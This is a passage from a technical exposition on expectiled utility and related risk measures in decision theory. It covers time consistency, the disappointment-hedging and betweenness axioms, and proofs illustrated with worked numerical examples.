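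This is a maximisation under a constraint, so we can attach a price $\lambda>0$ to the constraint and maximise $m+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(U-m)]$ freely. The result is the optimised certainty equivalent for the function $\lambda\ell$. It can't be lower than $Z_\ell(U)$, because $m=Z_\ell(U)$ is still available and the added term is not negative there. For one price the two are equal. Write $z=Z_\ell(U)$, suppose that $\ell$ is smooth, and set

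$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\ell'(U-z)]}.$$

At $m=z$, raising $m$ slightly now gains one unit and loses one unit, so the slope of the concave expression is zero and $z$ is its maximum. Since $\mathbb{E}[\ell(U-z)]=0$, the maximum is $z$ itself. Hence

$$Z_\ell(U)=\min_{\lambda>0}S_{\lambda\ell}(U).$$

Ararat, Hamel and Rudloff (2014), in *Set-valued shortfall and divergence risk measures*, prove the same relation by convex duality, without requiring $\ell$ to be smooth or even finite everywhere. They point out that, in practice, a user of an optimised certainty equivalent must specify how to weigh the remainder against the sure part, whereas a zero-level rule uses the most cautious weight for each act.

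The conjugate of $\lambda\ell$ is $\lambda\ell^*(y/\lambda)$, so the robust form of the first family gives the robust form of the second:

$$Z_\ell(U)=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}^Q[U]+\inf_{\lambda>0}\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell^*(\varphi/\lambda)\big]\Big\}.$$

For the expectile with $\beta\ge0$, $\ell^*(y)$ is zero if $y$ lies between 1 and $1+\beta$, and infinite otherwise. The penalty for $Q$ is therefore zero if some $\lambda$ satisfies

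$$\lambda\le\varphi\le\lambda(1+\beta)$$

in every state, and infinite if none does. Nature is free to choose where the band of permitted densities begins, but the top of the band is always $1+\beta$ times the bottom. So the rule limits only the ratio of the largest to the smallest density, which is why its set is a Hilbert ball. Since a density must average one, only values of $\lambda$ between $1/(1+\beta)$ and 1 are possible. Armenti, Crépey and colleagues (2015), in *Multivariate Shortfall Risk Allocation and Systemic Risk*, find the same restriction for losses, including losses shared among several banks.

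With $\beta=1$, the band runs from $\lambda$ to $2\lambda$. Some bands give the following values for $X$ and for the same act with its best outcome raised from 12 to 48:

| $\lambda$ | Permitted densities | $X$ | $X$ with 48 in state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 4/7 | 4/7 to 8/7 | 5.14 | 10.29 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 to 4/3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 4/5 | 4/5 to 8/5 | 4.8 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 6 | 15 |

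The three middle rows correspond to the three possible cuts between disappointing and other outcomes, so choosing $\lambda$ means choosing the cut. The value is lowest at $\lambda=2/3$ for $X$ and at $\lambda=4/7$ for the improved act. A rule that kept the densities between 2/3 and 4/3 would therefore value the improved act more highly than the expectile does.

*Robust optimized certainty equivalents and quantiles for loss positions with distribution uncertainty* (2023) derives a condition of the same form for an expectile-type rule that also allows for an uncertain distribution. The density must again lie between two bounds after some rescaling. For a cautious person, the permitted ratio between the bounds is larger than for the ordinary expectile at the same level, so doubt about the distribution has the same effect as a higher $\beta$.

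For the exponential function the free scale changes nothing. With $\ell(x)=(1-e^{-\gamma x})/\gamma$, the penalty at price $\lambda$ is

$$\frac1\gamma\big(R(Q\,\|\,P)-\log\lambda-1+\lambda\big),$$

where $R$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is lowest at $\lambda=1$ for every $Q$, so the zero-level rule and the optimised certainty equivalent are both the entropic rule.

### When the news arrives in stages

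So far the person learns everything at once. Suppose instead that she first learns which of two pairs contains the true state, and only later which state of that pair it is. She can value each pair with the conditional probabilities, treat the two results as the outcomes of a new act, and value that. A rule is time-consistent if this calculation gives the same value as a single step. For $X$ the results are:

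| Rule | One step | {0, 12} or {3, 9} first | {0, 3} or {9, 12} first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Expectile, $\beta=1$ | 4.5 | 13/3 ≈ 4.33 | 4 |
| Entropic, $\gamma=0.25$ | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Expected shortfall at 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The expectile of an even chance of 0 or 12 is 4, and that of an even chance of 3 or 9 is 5. An even chance of 4 or 5 then has expectile 13/3. If the same four outcomes are instead paired as 0 with 3 and 9 with 12, the pairs have expectiles 1 and 10, and an even chance of those has expectile 4. The entropic rule gives the same value for either pairing because the average of $e^{-\gamma U}$ over all states is the average of its averages over the pairs.

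A person who recomputes the expectile after each piece of news can end up regretting her choice whatever she learns. Let $W$ pay 4.1 if the state is in the pair {0, 12} and 5.1 if it is in {3, 9}. At the start $W$ is worth about 4.43, so she prefers $X$, which is worth 4.5. If she learns that the pair is {0, 12}, $X$ is worth 4 and $W$ pays 4.1. If she learns that it is {3, 9}, $X$ is worth 5 and $W$ pays 5.1. In both cases she wants to exchange $X$ for $W$, and she could have foreseen this.

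The robust form explains why the staged values are lower. In a single step, Nature doubles the odds of one event. In two steps, it doubles the odds of the worse pair and then, within each pair, the odds of the worse state. For the split into {0, 3} and {9, 12}, the four states get probabilities 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, under which $X$ has an expected utility of 4. The largest probability is four times the smallest, so this distribution lies outside the Hilbert ball, which allows only a factor of two. With $n$ stages, the factor can reach $(1+\beta)^n$.

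In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced the term "rectangular" for the sets of probabilities that avoid this problem. A set is rectangular if combining the first-stage probabilities from one member with the conditional probabilities after each piece of news from any other members always produces a member of the set. Minimising separately at each stage then adds no new options, so it gives the same value as minimising in a single step. A disappointment-averse person could make her choices consistent by enlarging the ball until it is rectangular, but the enlarged set depends on the order of the news. One split gives $X$ a value of 13/3 and the other a value of 4, although the lottery is the same.

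Two sets that treat equally likely states alike are rectangular for every order of news: the set that contains only $P$, and the set of all probabilities that assign zero to every event with zero probability under $P$. The first gives the mean and the second gives the worst outcome. The entropic rule is consistent because of its penalty. A log density is the sum of a first-stage part and a conditional part, so penalizing Nature's distortions stage by stage gives the same expected total as penalizing them in one step.

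### Why only the entropic family remains

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that there are no other possibilities if the value must depend only on the distribution. Their theorem concerns monotone, constant-additive and normalised rules in a world where a new, independent random draw arrives in each period. The rule must also be relevant, meaning that an act which loses something with positive probability and otherwise yields zero has a value below zero. Such a rule is law-invariant and time-consistent if and only if, for some $\gamma$, it is

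$$-\frac1\gamma\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\gamma U}],$$

including the limits $\gamma=0$, which is the mean, and $\gamma=\infty$, which is the worst outcome. Negative values of $\gamma$ describe a taste for risk. The only positively homogeneous members are the two limits, so the theorem excludes every expectile with $\beta\ne0$ and expected shortfall at every level below one.

The proof shows how much the value of one small coin toss determines. In terms of gains, it runs as follows:

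1. Take a fair toss for plus or minus a small amount $\varepsilon$, and add the compensation that makes it worth exactly zero. Find the $\gamma$ for which the entropic rule also values the compensated toss at zero.
2. A fresh, independent copy of this toss must be worth zero at every later date and after any news. Otherwise time consistency would give two acts with the same distribution different values.
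3. Someone who keeps playing such tosses, and stops according to any rule with a fixed time limit, therefore holds an act worth exactly the amount she started with. The same holds under the entropic rule.
4. With small enough tosses and a suitable stopping rule, her final amount can come as close as we like to any bounded distribution. The two rules therefore agree on all bounded acts.

Step 4 is a version of Skorohod's embedding theorem, which reproduces a given distribution by stopping a random walk at the right moments.

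Kupper and Schachermayer also prove a version of the theorem without constant additivity, assuming strict monotonicity and continuity instead. The evaluation must then be $u^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[u(X)])$ for some increasing function $u$, which is the certainty equivalent of expected utility. Adding constant additivity restricts $u$ to the linear and exponential functions. So a person who cares only about distributions and evaluates acts consistently over time behaves like an expected-utility maximiser, and a disappointment-averse person must give up one of these two requirements.

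The original proof uses infinitely many periods. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that two are enough, without assuming concavity or continuity, so the conflict arises even with a single piece of intermediate news.

The coefficient $\gamma$ must also stay constant for the staged and one-step values to agree. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) studies entropic rules whose coefficient changes with time and information. If $\gamma$ falls over time, the staged value can exceed the one-step value, and if it rises, the staged value can be lower. For example, a person who uses $\gamma=0.25$ before the first news and simple averages after it values both pairs {0, 12} and {3, 9} at 6. Her staged value for $X$ is 6, while her one-step value is 3.60.

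### Asking for less consistency, or for less law invariance

Kupper and Schachermayer report a result by Weber that starts from a weaker form of consistency. If an act will be acceptable whatever the person learns, it must be acceptable now, and if it will be unacceptable whatever she learns, it must be unacceptable now. For concave, law-invariant rules, this condition leads to the zero-level rules. They satisfy it because the expectation $\mathbb{E}[\ell(U-m)]$ is an average of its conditional values, and an average can't be negative if none of its values is.

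Expected shortfall violates even this weaker requirement. Suppose an act guarantees a utility of 2 after one piece of news and, after another, equally likely piece, has four equally likely utilities of 0, 4, 10 and 10. At level 1/2, the act will be worth 2 after either piece of news. Before the news, it is worth only 1.5, because its worst half consists of the 0, with probability 1/8, and the 2, with probability 3/8. This cannot happen with the expectile, because an act that will be worth $m$ after any news is already worth $m$. The expectile's conflict over $X$ and $W$ arises because $W$ pays different amounts after different news, and the weaker requirement covers only comparisons with a fixed amount.

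The alternative is to keep full consistency and let the value depend on when information arrives. Beiglböck and colleagues call a rule adapted-law-invariant if it gives equal values to acts that have the same distribution and whose outcomes are revealed in the same way over time. Two bets with the same chance of winning may then differ in value if one depends on today's draw and the other on tomorrow's. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that, among relevant rules that satisfy a mild continuity condition, the time-consistent ones are exactly those that work backwards, applying a law-invariant rule at each stage. The rule may differ from one stage to the next.

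This class is far larger than the entropic family. If every stage is also concave and positively homogeneous, the value at time $t$ takes the form

$$V_t=\inf_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t}\int \mathrm{ES}_p(V_{t+1}\mid\text{news up to }t)\,\nu(dp),$$

where $\mathrm{ES}_p$ is the expected shortfall at level $p$ and each $\nu$ in the set $\mathcal{M}_t$ is a way of averaging over levels. Nature chooses a new average at every stage. An expectile applied stage by stage is one such rule, with 13/3 and 4 as its values for $X$ under the two splits. A person who follows it with $\beta=1$ values $X$ at 4.5 if all the news comes at once, in either period. She would give up as much as half a unit of utility to avoid first hearing whether the outcome is one of the two low ones.

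## Singling out expectiled utility by aversion to shared disappointments

A person with $\beta=1$ values the act $X$, with utilities 0, 3, 9 and 12, at 4.5. Taking two thirds of the mean plus one third of the average of the worst half, the rule that keeps all densities between 2/3 and 4/3, gives the same value. Both rules have a reference probability, are constant-additive and positively homogeneous, and give the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities. The axioms for maxmin expected utility therefore don't distinguish between them. Bellini and colleagues add an axiom about acts that disappoint in the same states, and only expectiled utility satisfies it together with the others.

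### Disappointment hedging

Suppose a person holds an act $W$ and can mix it, half and half, with either $X$ or an equally good act $Y$. Disappointment hedging requires that

$$X\sim Y\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tfrac12W\oplus\tfrac12X\ \precsim\ \tfrac12W\oplus\tfrac12Y$$

whenever $W$ and $X$ have the same disappointing states, that is, whenever

$$\{\omega: W(\omega)\prec W\}=\{\omega: X(\omega)\prec X\}.$$

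The axiom covers all acts with finitely many outcomes. If $X$ disappoints in exactly the states where $W$ does, $X$ cannot make up for a bad result from $W$, but $Y$ might, so mixing $W$ with $Y$ must be at least as good as mixing $W$ with $X$. As before, $\oplus$ averages utilities state by state.

Suppose the person with $\beta=1$ holds the act $X$ from the running example and mixes it with each of four acts. All four acts have the same distribution as $X$, so she values each of them at 4.5.

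| Act mixed with $X$ | Its disappointing states | Mixture | Value of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 9, 12), which is $X$ | 1, 2 | (0, 3, 9, 12) | 4.5 |
| (3, 0, 12, 9) | 1, 2 | (1.5, 1.5, 10.5, 10.5) | 4.5 |
| (0, 9, 3, 12) | 1, 3 | (0, 6, 6, 12) | 4.8 |
| (12, 9, 3, 0), which is $Z$ | 3, 4 | (6, 6, 6, 6) | 6 |

The mixture in the second row is worth no more than $X$, even though its worst outcome is better and its outcomes are less spread out. Averaging has moved utility between two states that both disappoint, so the total shortfall from 4.5 is still 6. Only an act that does well in a state where $X$ disappoints can reduce that total.

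Disappointment hedging is stronger than ambiguity hedging, the axiom that a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. An act disappoints in the same states as itself, so setting $W=X$ in disappointment hedging gives ambiguity hedging.

Which acts offer a hedge depends on the person. Someone with $\beta=8$ values $X$ at 2, and it disappoints her only in state 1, while (3, 0, 12, 9) disappoints her only in state 2. She values their mixture, in the second row, at 2.4, which is more than she values either act alone.

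Bellini and colleagues introduced the axiom in a 2024 paper. They stated it with sums instead of averages and motivated it by the pooling of financial risks. Pooling can reduce risk through diversification, but pooling positions that lose money at the same time makes the bad scenario worse. Their example is excessive leverage, which they describe as the opposite of hedging.

### The Expectiled Utility Theorem

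The main theorem of Bellini and colleagues is that a preference over acts with finitely many outcomes satisfies probabilistic sophistication, invariant biseparability and disappointment hedging exactly when it ranks acts by their expectiled utility. The value of an act $X$ is then $\mathbb{E}_\beta[u(X)]$, where $\mathbb{E}_\beta$ is the expectile with some coefficient $\beta\ge0$ and $u$ is some nonconstant continuous utility function. The coefficient $\beta$ is unique, and $u$ is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

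Reversing the preference between the two mixtures gives an axiom called elation speculating, and the theorem then holds with $-1<\beta\le0$. For example, a person with $\beta=-1/2$ values $X$ and $Z$ at 7.5 each but their average at 6, so she would rather have all her good outcomes together. Expected utility satisfies both axioms because under it a mixture is always worth the average of its ingredients' values.

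The theorem places conditions on the outcomes and on the states. Outcomes must form a connected and separable metric space. Connectedness means that the space cannot be split into separate pieces, so a continuous utility function takes every value between any two of its values. Amounts of money form a connected space. The nine experiences in the running, strength training and climbing example do not, so we would have to imagine a continuum of experiences between them. Separability means that some countable list of outcomes comes arbitrarily close to every outcome.

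The reference probability must either have no atoms or be uniform on a finite set of at least two states. If the probabilities in the finite case are unequal, the theorem can fail. Suppose two states have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and a person values a bet that yields a utility of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second at 0.3, and the reverse bet at 0.5. She values every other act by putting a weight of 0.3 on the first state if its utility is higher, or 0.5 on the second state if its utility is higher. Her preferences satisfy all three conditions of the theorem. But an expectile gives the first bet a value of 0.3 only if $\beta=5/9$, and the second a value of 0.5 only if $\beta=1/2$, so no single coefficient fits her choices.

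### Starting from weaker assumptions

Invariant biseparability includes constant additivity and positive homogeneity. Two further theorems by Bellini and colleagues show that these assumptions are not needed when mixtures come from another source.

| Acts | Assumed besides probabilistic sophistication and disappointment hedging | Source of mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| General outcomes | Invariant biseparability | The person's choices between bets |
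| Utilities | Completeness, transitivity, continuity, more sure utility is better | Ordinary averages |
| General outcomes | A monotone, continuous, normalised functional | Given in advance |

The second row is the theorem for acts whose outcomes are utilities, or rewards. Here we can also state the axiom with sums. If $U$ and $V$ are equally good, and $W$ disappoints in the same states as $U$, then $W+U$ is no better than $W+V$. Bellini and colleagues call this version disappointment aversion. It is equivalent to the version with averages, although we don't assume that doubling an act doubles its value. As with constant additivity, we must check the axiom in utility, not in money.

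The third row is the theorem for rational preferences, the broadest class in the procedure for finding robust forms. That class contains the multiplier rule (the entropic rule), which has a reference probability and satisfies ambiguity hedging, so the theorem implies that it violates disappointment hedging. Disappointment hedging requires two copies of an act to be worth twice as much as one, but with $\gamma=0.25$ the multiplier rule assigns 3.60 to $X$ and only 4.70 to two copies of it.

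The drawback of this generality is that, for rational preferences, we normally have to assume the mixtures instead of finding them from bets. If the mixtures are coin tosses, they restore risk independence, which rules out the Allais reversal.

### From the axiom to additivity

One direction of the proof is short. Suppose that $W$ and $U$ list the utilities of two acts that both disappoint exactly on the event $D$. On $D$ both are below their values, and off $D$ neither is, so their sum is below the sum of their values exactly on $D$. Adding the two balance equations then shows that

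$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[W+U]=\mathbb{E}_\beta[W]+\mathbb{E}_\beta[U].$$

The same reweighting $Q_D$ is the worst case for $U$, $W$ and their sum. If we replace $U$ with an equally good $V$, the worst cases for $V$ and $W$ may differ, but a single probability must be used for their sum. The value of $V+W$ is therefore at least the value of $V$ plus the value of $W$, as the axiom requires.

For the converse, write $I$ for the functional that gives each list of utilities its value. Probabilistic sophistication makes $I$ strictly monotone. The following steps use only this, continuity and the axiom in terms of sums:

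1. *Adding a sure amount $m$ to $U$ raises its value by $m$.* Let $c=I(U)$. The sure amounts $m$ and $c$ have no disappointing states at all, so they disappoint together. Replacing $c$ by the equally good $U$ therefore cannot hurt, and $I(m+U)\ge m+c$. For the other inequality, let $T$ pay $m$ where $U$ disappoints and $m+\varepsilon$ elsewhere. Its value lies strictly between the two payoffs, so $T$ disappoints exactly where $U$ does, and the axiom gives $I(T+U)\le I(T+c)$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this becomes $I(m+U)\le m+c$.
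2. *A sum is worth at least as much as its parts.* Take a risky act $V$ and a tiny bet $T$ that pays $\varepsilon$ where $V$ does not disappoint and zero elsewhere. These two disappoint together. By step 1, any act $U$ becomes as good as $T$ if we add the sure amount $I(T)-I(U)$. The axiom then gives $I(V+T)\le I(V+U)+I(T)-I(U)$, and letting $\varepsilon$ shrink gives $I(V)+I(U)\le I(V+U)$.
3. *Values add up exactly for acts that disappoint together.* If $U$ and $V$ do so, replacing $U$ by its sure value cannot hurt, so $I(U+V)\le I(U)+I(V)$. Step 2 gives the reverse inequality.
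4. *Multiplying an act by a positive number multiplies its value.* An act disappoints together with itself, so $2U$ is worth twice as much as $U$ and disappoints in the same states. Adding $U$ again gives $3U$, and so on. This covers all fractions, and continuity covers the remaining numbers.

For general outcomes, the utilities may be confined to an interval, and the sum of two acts can fall outside it. The proof for rational preferences therefore uses averages instead of sums. It shows that halving an act halves its value, extends this to all other fractions, and then uses scaling to define the value of acts outside the interval.

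### From additivity to a single ratio

Bellini and colleagues complete the argument by proving that a functional is an expectile, for some $\beta>-1$, if and only if it is strictly monotone in the sense of probabilistic sophistication, constant-additive, positively homogeneous and additive for acts that disappoint together. They compare this result to the Riesz representation theorem, which represents a linear functional as an integral. An expectile is linear within each group of acts that share their disappointing states, but not in general.

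We start with $n$ equally likely states. By constant additivity, we only need to find the acts with a value of zero. We fix a nonempty proper subset $S$ of the states and consider the zero-value acts that disappoint in exactly the states outside $S$.

**Linear weights for each set.** An act that pays zero outside $S$ and positive amounts on $S$ that are not too far apart has a positive value below its smallest positive payoff, so it disappoints exactly outside $S$. Since all such acts disappoint in the same states, $I$ is additive over them. It is also monotone, so it is a weighted sum of their payoffs. For instance, with $\beta=1$, four states and $S=\{3,4\}$, the act $(0,0,a,b)$ is worth $(a+b)/6$. In the same way, acts that pay zero on $S$ and similar negative amounts outside it have a second set of weights. In the example, $(-a,-b,0,0)$ is worth $-(a+b)/3$.

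Now let $U$ be any act in the group, so $I(U)=0$. Choose a large number $\eta$, and write $1_S$ for the act that pays 1 on $S$ and 0 elsewhere, and $1_{S^c}$ for the act that does the opposite. Then

$$U+\eta1_S-\eta1_{S^c}=(U+\eta)1_S+(U-\eta)1_{S^c}.$$

All the terms on both sides disappoint exactly outside $S$, so we can add up their values on each side. The large number cancels, and what remains is

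$$\sum_{i\in S}p_i\,U(i)=\sum_{j\notin S}q_j\,|U(j)|,$$

where the $p_i$ are the first set of weights and the $q_j$ the second. Subtracting 4.5 from $X$ gives $(-4.5,-1.5,4.5,7.5)$, which is worth zero. The two sides of the equation are then $12/6$ and $6/3$, both equal to 2.

**Equal weights within each set.** Exchanging the payoffs of two states in $S$ changes neither the distribution nor the value. The new act still disappoints exactly outside $S$, so the same equation holds for it. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two states have the same weight. The same argument works for two states outside $S$. Only one number then remains to be determined for each $S$, the ratio of the weight on a state outside $S$ to the weight on a state in $S$. Acts that pay one amount on the set and another outside it show that this ratio is the same for any two sets with equally many states.

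**One ratio for all sets.** So far the ratio could still depend on how many states disappoint. To exclude this, consider the act $(-f,-f,-\varepsilon,1)$, and choose $f$ so that the act is worth zero. While $\varepsilon$ is positive, three states disappoint. When $\varepsilon$ reaches zero, the third payoff equals the value of the act, so only two states do. Suppose the ratio were 5/3 with three disappointing states and 2 with two. As $\varepsilon$ fell to zero, $f$ would approach 0.3, because then $1=\tfrac53\cdot2f$. But at $\varepsilon=0$ it would have to be 0.25, because $1=2\cdot2f$. A continuous and strictly monotone functional does not allow such a jump, so the two ratios must be equal. The same construction works for any two sizes. Call the common ratio $1+\beta$. The equation above is then the balance equation,

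$$\mathbb{E}[U^+]=(1+\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[(-U)^+],$$

and constant additivity extends it from acts worth zero to all others. Since sums are worth at least as much as their parts, $\beta$ cannot be negative.

If the space has no atoms, we can divide the states into two equally likely events, each of these into two more, and so on. The finite result gives a coefficient $\beta$ for each division. These coefficients are all equal, because a bet that pays 1 on one of the first two events has value $1/(2+\beta)$, and this value is the same for every division. For any act, we can rearrange the payoffs in increasing order and round them down and up to fit a division. By monotonicity, the act's value lies between the expectiles of the two rounded acts. Both converge to the act's expectile as the divisions become finer, so the act's value equals its expectile.

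### A rule that fails the axiom

The rule with two thirds of the mean and one third of the average of the worst half satisfies every condition of the theorem except disappointment hedging. To find a violation, take the acts

$$A=(0,1,2,13),\qquad B=(2,1,0,13).$$

$A$ and $B$ each have a mean of 4 and a worst-half average of 1/2, so both have a value of $17/6\approx2.83$ under the rule. Both disappoint in states 1, 2 and 3. Adding a second copy of $A$ to $A$ doubles the value to $17/3\approx5.67$. Adding $B$ to $A$ instead gives $(2,2,2,26)$, which has a mean of 8 and a worst-half average of 2, and so a value of 6. This violates the axiom, which requires that adding $B$ be no better than adding an equally good alternative such as $A$.

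The expectile with $\beta=1$ is $19/7$ for both $A$ and $B$ and $38/7$ for their sum, exactly twice as much, because it gives the same extra weight to states 1, 2 and 3, which all disappoint. The rival rule gives extra weight to only the two worst states, which are 1 and 2 for $A$ but 2 and 3 for $B$. Its value therefore rises when payoffs are smoothed among states that all disappoint.

Simple bets already suggest that no single $\beta$ can describe the rival rule. The following bets pay 1 in the winning states and 0 in the others:

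| Losing states out of 4 | Value under the rival rule | $\beta$ that gives this value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The two rules agree on $X$ because two of its states disappoint, and these are also its worst half.

### The comparison with comonotonic acts

The rival rule satisfies an older axiom of a similar kind. Two acts are comonotonic if they never rank two states in opposite ways. In terms of payoffs,

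$$\big(U(\omega)-U(\omega')\big)\big(V(\omega)-V(\omega')\big)\ge0\qquad\text{for all }\omega,\omega'.$$

David Schmeidler's comonotonic independence (1989) requires that mixing two acts with a third does not reverse their ranking when all three are comonotonic. It leads to Choquet expected utility, in which the weight of a state depends on how its outcome ranks within the act. If outcomes are amounts of money, one can check whether two acts are comonotonic from a table of payoffs, without knowing anyone's preferences. For other outcomes, one only needs to know how the person ranks sure outcomes.

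Neither condition implies the other. $A$ and $B$ disappoint together but are not comonotonic, since $A$ is better in state 3 than in state 1 and $B$ is worse. $X$ and $A$ both increase from state 1 to state 4, so they are comonotonic. But with $\beta=1$, state 3 disappoints under $A$ and not under $X$. Each rule adds up exactly for one pair and gives the other pair a bonus:

| Rule | $A+B$ | Separate values of $A$ and $B$ | $X+A$ | Separate values of $X$ and $A$ |
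|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile, $\beta=1$ | 5.43 | 5.43 | 7.33 | 7.21 |
| Rival rule | 6 | 5.67 | 7.33 | 7.33 |

Wang (2024), in *Joint Disappointment and Duet Expectile Preferences*, places both conditions in one family. Take any relation between acts, and require that adding a related act is never better than adding an equally good alternative. Each relation then singles out a different class of rules:

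| Relation between the acts | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Comonotonic | Concave Choquet integrals |
| Worst outcomes concentrated in the same event | Expected shortfall |
| Ranking the states in opposite ways | The mean |
| Disappointing in the same states | Expectiles with $\beta\ge0$ |

(These results also require some standard conditions and come from different papers.) Of the four relations, only the last depends on the person's attitude to uncertainty.

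This difference also affects the proofs. A sure amount is comonotonic with every act. If $U$ and $V$ are comonotonic, Wang can therefore replace $V$ by its certainty equivalent, or the certainty equivalent by $V$, and neither replacement makes the sum worse. So $U+V$ is exactly as good as $U$ plus the certainty equivalent of $V$, and a second such replacement shows that values add up. This shortcut isn't available with shared disappointments, because a sure amount never disappoints and every risky act disappoints in some state, so the two never disappoint together. The first two steps of the proof above therefore need the tiny bets with a payoff of $\varepsilon$.

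### Is the axiom too hard to check?

One might object that we can't tell which acts disappointment hedging covers until we know the person's certainty equivalents, which the theory is supposed to explain. We need them to determine whether two acts disappoint together. An experimenter testing comonotonic independence can prepare one list of acts for all participants, but the same pair of acts may fall under disappointment hedging for one participant and not for another, as happens with $X$ and (3, 0, 12, 9) when one has $\beta=1$ and the other $\beta=8$.

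The best reply is that applying the axiom doesn't require knowing an act's certainty equivalent, only which of its outcomes are worse than the act itself, and we can learn this from a few choices between the act and its outcomes. If a person prefers $X$ to a sure 3 and a sure 9 to $X$, then $X$ disappoints her in states 1 and 2, whatever its exact value. For $A$ and $B$, one comparison is enough, because anyone who prefers $A$ to a sure 2 is disappointed by it in states 1, 2 and 3. Under expectiled utility, this includes everyone with $\beta$ below 8/3. The experimenter also needn't search for two acts that the person values equally, since $A$ and $B$ have the same distribution. A person who holds $A$ should then be indifferent between adding $A$ and adding $B$, and a strict preference for adding $B$ would count against the axiom.

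The dependence on preferences isn't new either. Gul's theory keeps the independence axiom only for lotteries that split the same way into elating and disappointing prizes, and this split depends on how the person ranks each lottery against its prizes. As Bellini and colleagues point out, his axioms do not require people to dislike disappointment, and that dislike appears only in the sign of $\beta$ in the resulting formula. Disappointment hedging expresses it as a condition on choices.

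This reply works well for testing the theory but is less convincing if the axiom is meant as advice. A person can decide whether she accepts comonotonic independence before she has valued any uncertain act, and then use it to work out values. She can't use disappointment hedging this way, because she must already have decided whether $X$ is better than a sure 3 before she can apply it to $X$.

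## Singling it out by betweenness or by scoring forecasts

Disappointment hedging compares the states in which two acts disappoint, so it can't be stated for lotteries. A second characterisation uses an older axiom, betweenness, which concerns only random choices between equally good prospects. The main step of its proof comes from research on evaluating forecasts of financial risk.

### Straight indifference curves

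The independence axiom of expected utility requires that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. Betweenness keeps only a special case. If two lotteries $p$ and $q$ are equally good, then every random choice between them is exactly as good as either:

$$p\sim q\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda p+(1-\lambda)q\sim p\qquad(0\le\lambda\le1).$$

Chew studied preferences of this kind in 1983, and Dekel axiomatised a general class of them in 1986. In that class, the utility function can vary with the level of value. Gul's equation $v=\mathbb{E}[k_v(X)]$ has this form, since the adjusted utility $k_v$ changes with $v$.

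A drawing makes the difference from independence visible. Take lotteries over the utilities 0, 6 and 12, and plot the probability of 12 against the probability of 0. Under betweenness, the points between two equally good lotteries are as good as the two themselves, so indifference curves are straight lines. Independence also makes them parallel. For expected utility with these three outcomes, every line has slope 1: moving one percentage point of probability from 6 to 0 requires moving one point from 6 to 12 in return. For a person with $\beta=1$, the balance equation gives the following slopes:

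| Value of the lotteries on the line | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

Her lines become steeper until the lottery's value reaches the middle outcome, then flatten. She therefore needs the most compensation for an extra chance of the worst outcome when the lottery is worth about as much as the middle outcome.

### Why expectiles pass and expected shortfall fails

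Suppose that two lotteries both have the expectile $m$. Each then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[(U-m)^+]-(1+\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[(m-U)^+]=0.$$

With $m$ held fixed, the left side of the balance equation is the average of a fixed function of the outcome. If two distributions both have expectile $m$, the left side is zero for each, so its weighted average, which is its value for a mixture of the two, is also zero. The equation has only one solution, so the mixture also has expectile $m$.

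The same argument works for every zero-level rule, because the condition $\mathbb{E}[\ell(U-m)]\ge0$ is also linear in the probabilities. It doesn't work for expected shortfall. Take the act $A$ from the previous section, with equally likely utilities 0, 1, 2 and 13, and let a fair coin decide between $A$ and a sure utility equal to $A$'s own value:

| Rule | Value of $A$ | Value of the toss |
|---|---|---|
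| Mean | 4 | 4 |
| Expectile, $\beta=1$ | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Entropic, $\gamma=0.25$ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Two thirds mean, one third worst half | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| Expected shortfall at 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

For expected shortfall, the worst half of $A$ consists of 0 and 1. After the toss, the worst half consists of 0, with probability 1/8, and the sure 0.5, with probability 3/8, so its average is 0.375. The person would give up as much as 0.125 to avoid a coin toss between two options she finds equally good.

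Under expected shortfall, a mixture of two lotteries is never worth more than the weighted average of their separate values. Expected shortfall is an optimised certainty equivalent, so it is the largest value of $\eta+\mathbb{E}[g(U-\eta)]$ over all sure amounts $\eta$. Each lottery has its own best $\eta$, but in a mixture the same $\eta$ has to be used for both. Someone who follows expected shortfall likes averaging two acts state by state, because that can offset bad outcomes, but never likes tossing a coin between them.

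### The theorem for acts

Bellini and colleagues state betweenness for acts using an event $\Lambda$ that is independent of both $X$ and $Y$. The combined act yields the outcome of $X$ if $\Lambda$ occurs and that of $Y$ otherwise, so its distribution is a mixture of the distributions of $X$ and $Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ are equally good, betweenness requires the combined act to be as good as either.

Their theorem assumes that $P$ has no atoms and that outcomes form a connected, separable metric space. A maxmin preference is then probabilistically sophisticated and satisfies betweenness if and only if it is expectiled utility with some $\beta\ge0$. If we replace the minimum over probabilities by a maximum, the theorem holds with $-1<\beta\le0$. As before, $\beta$ is unique, and utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

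The theorem for disappointment hedging also covers finitely many equally likely states, but this theorem can't. With five such states, suppose an act gives some outcome in $j$ of them and an event contains $k$ of them, where $j$ and $k$ are between 1 and 4. If the event were independent of the act, it would contain exactly $jk/5$ of the states where the act gives that outcome, but $jk/5$ is never a whole number. So only the impossible and certain events are independent of a risky act, and betweenness places no restriction on choices.

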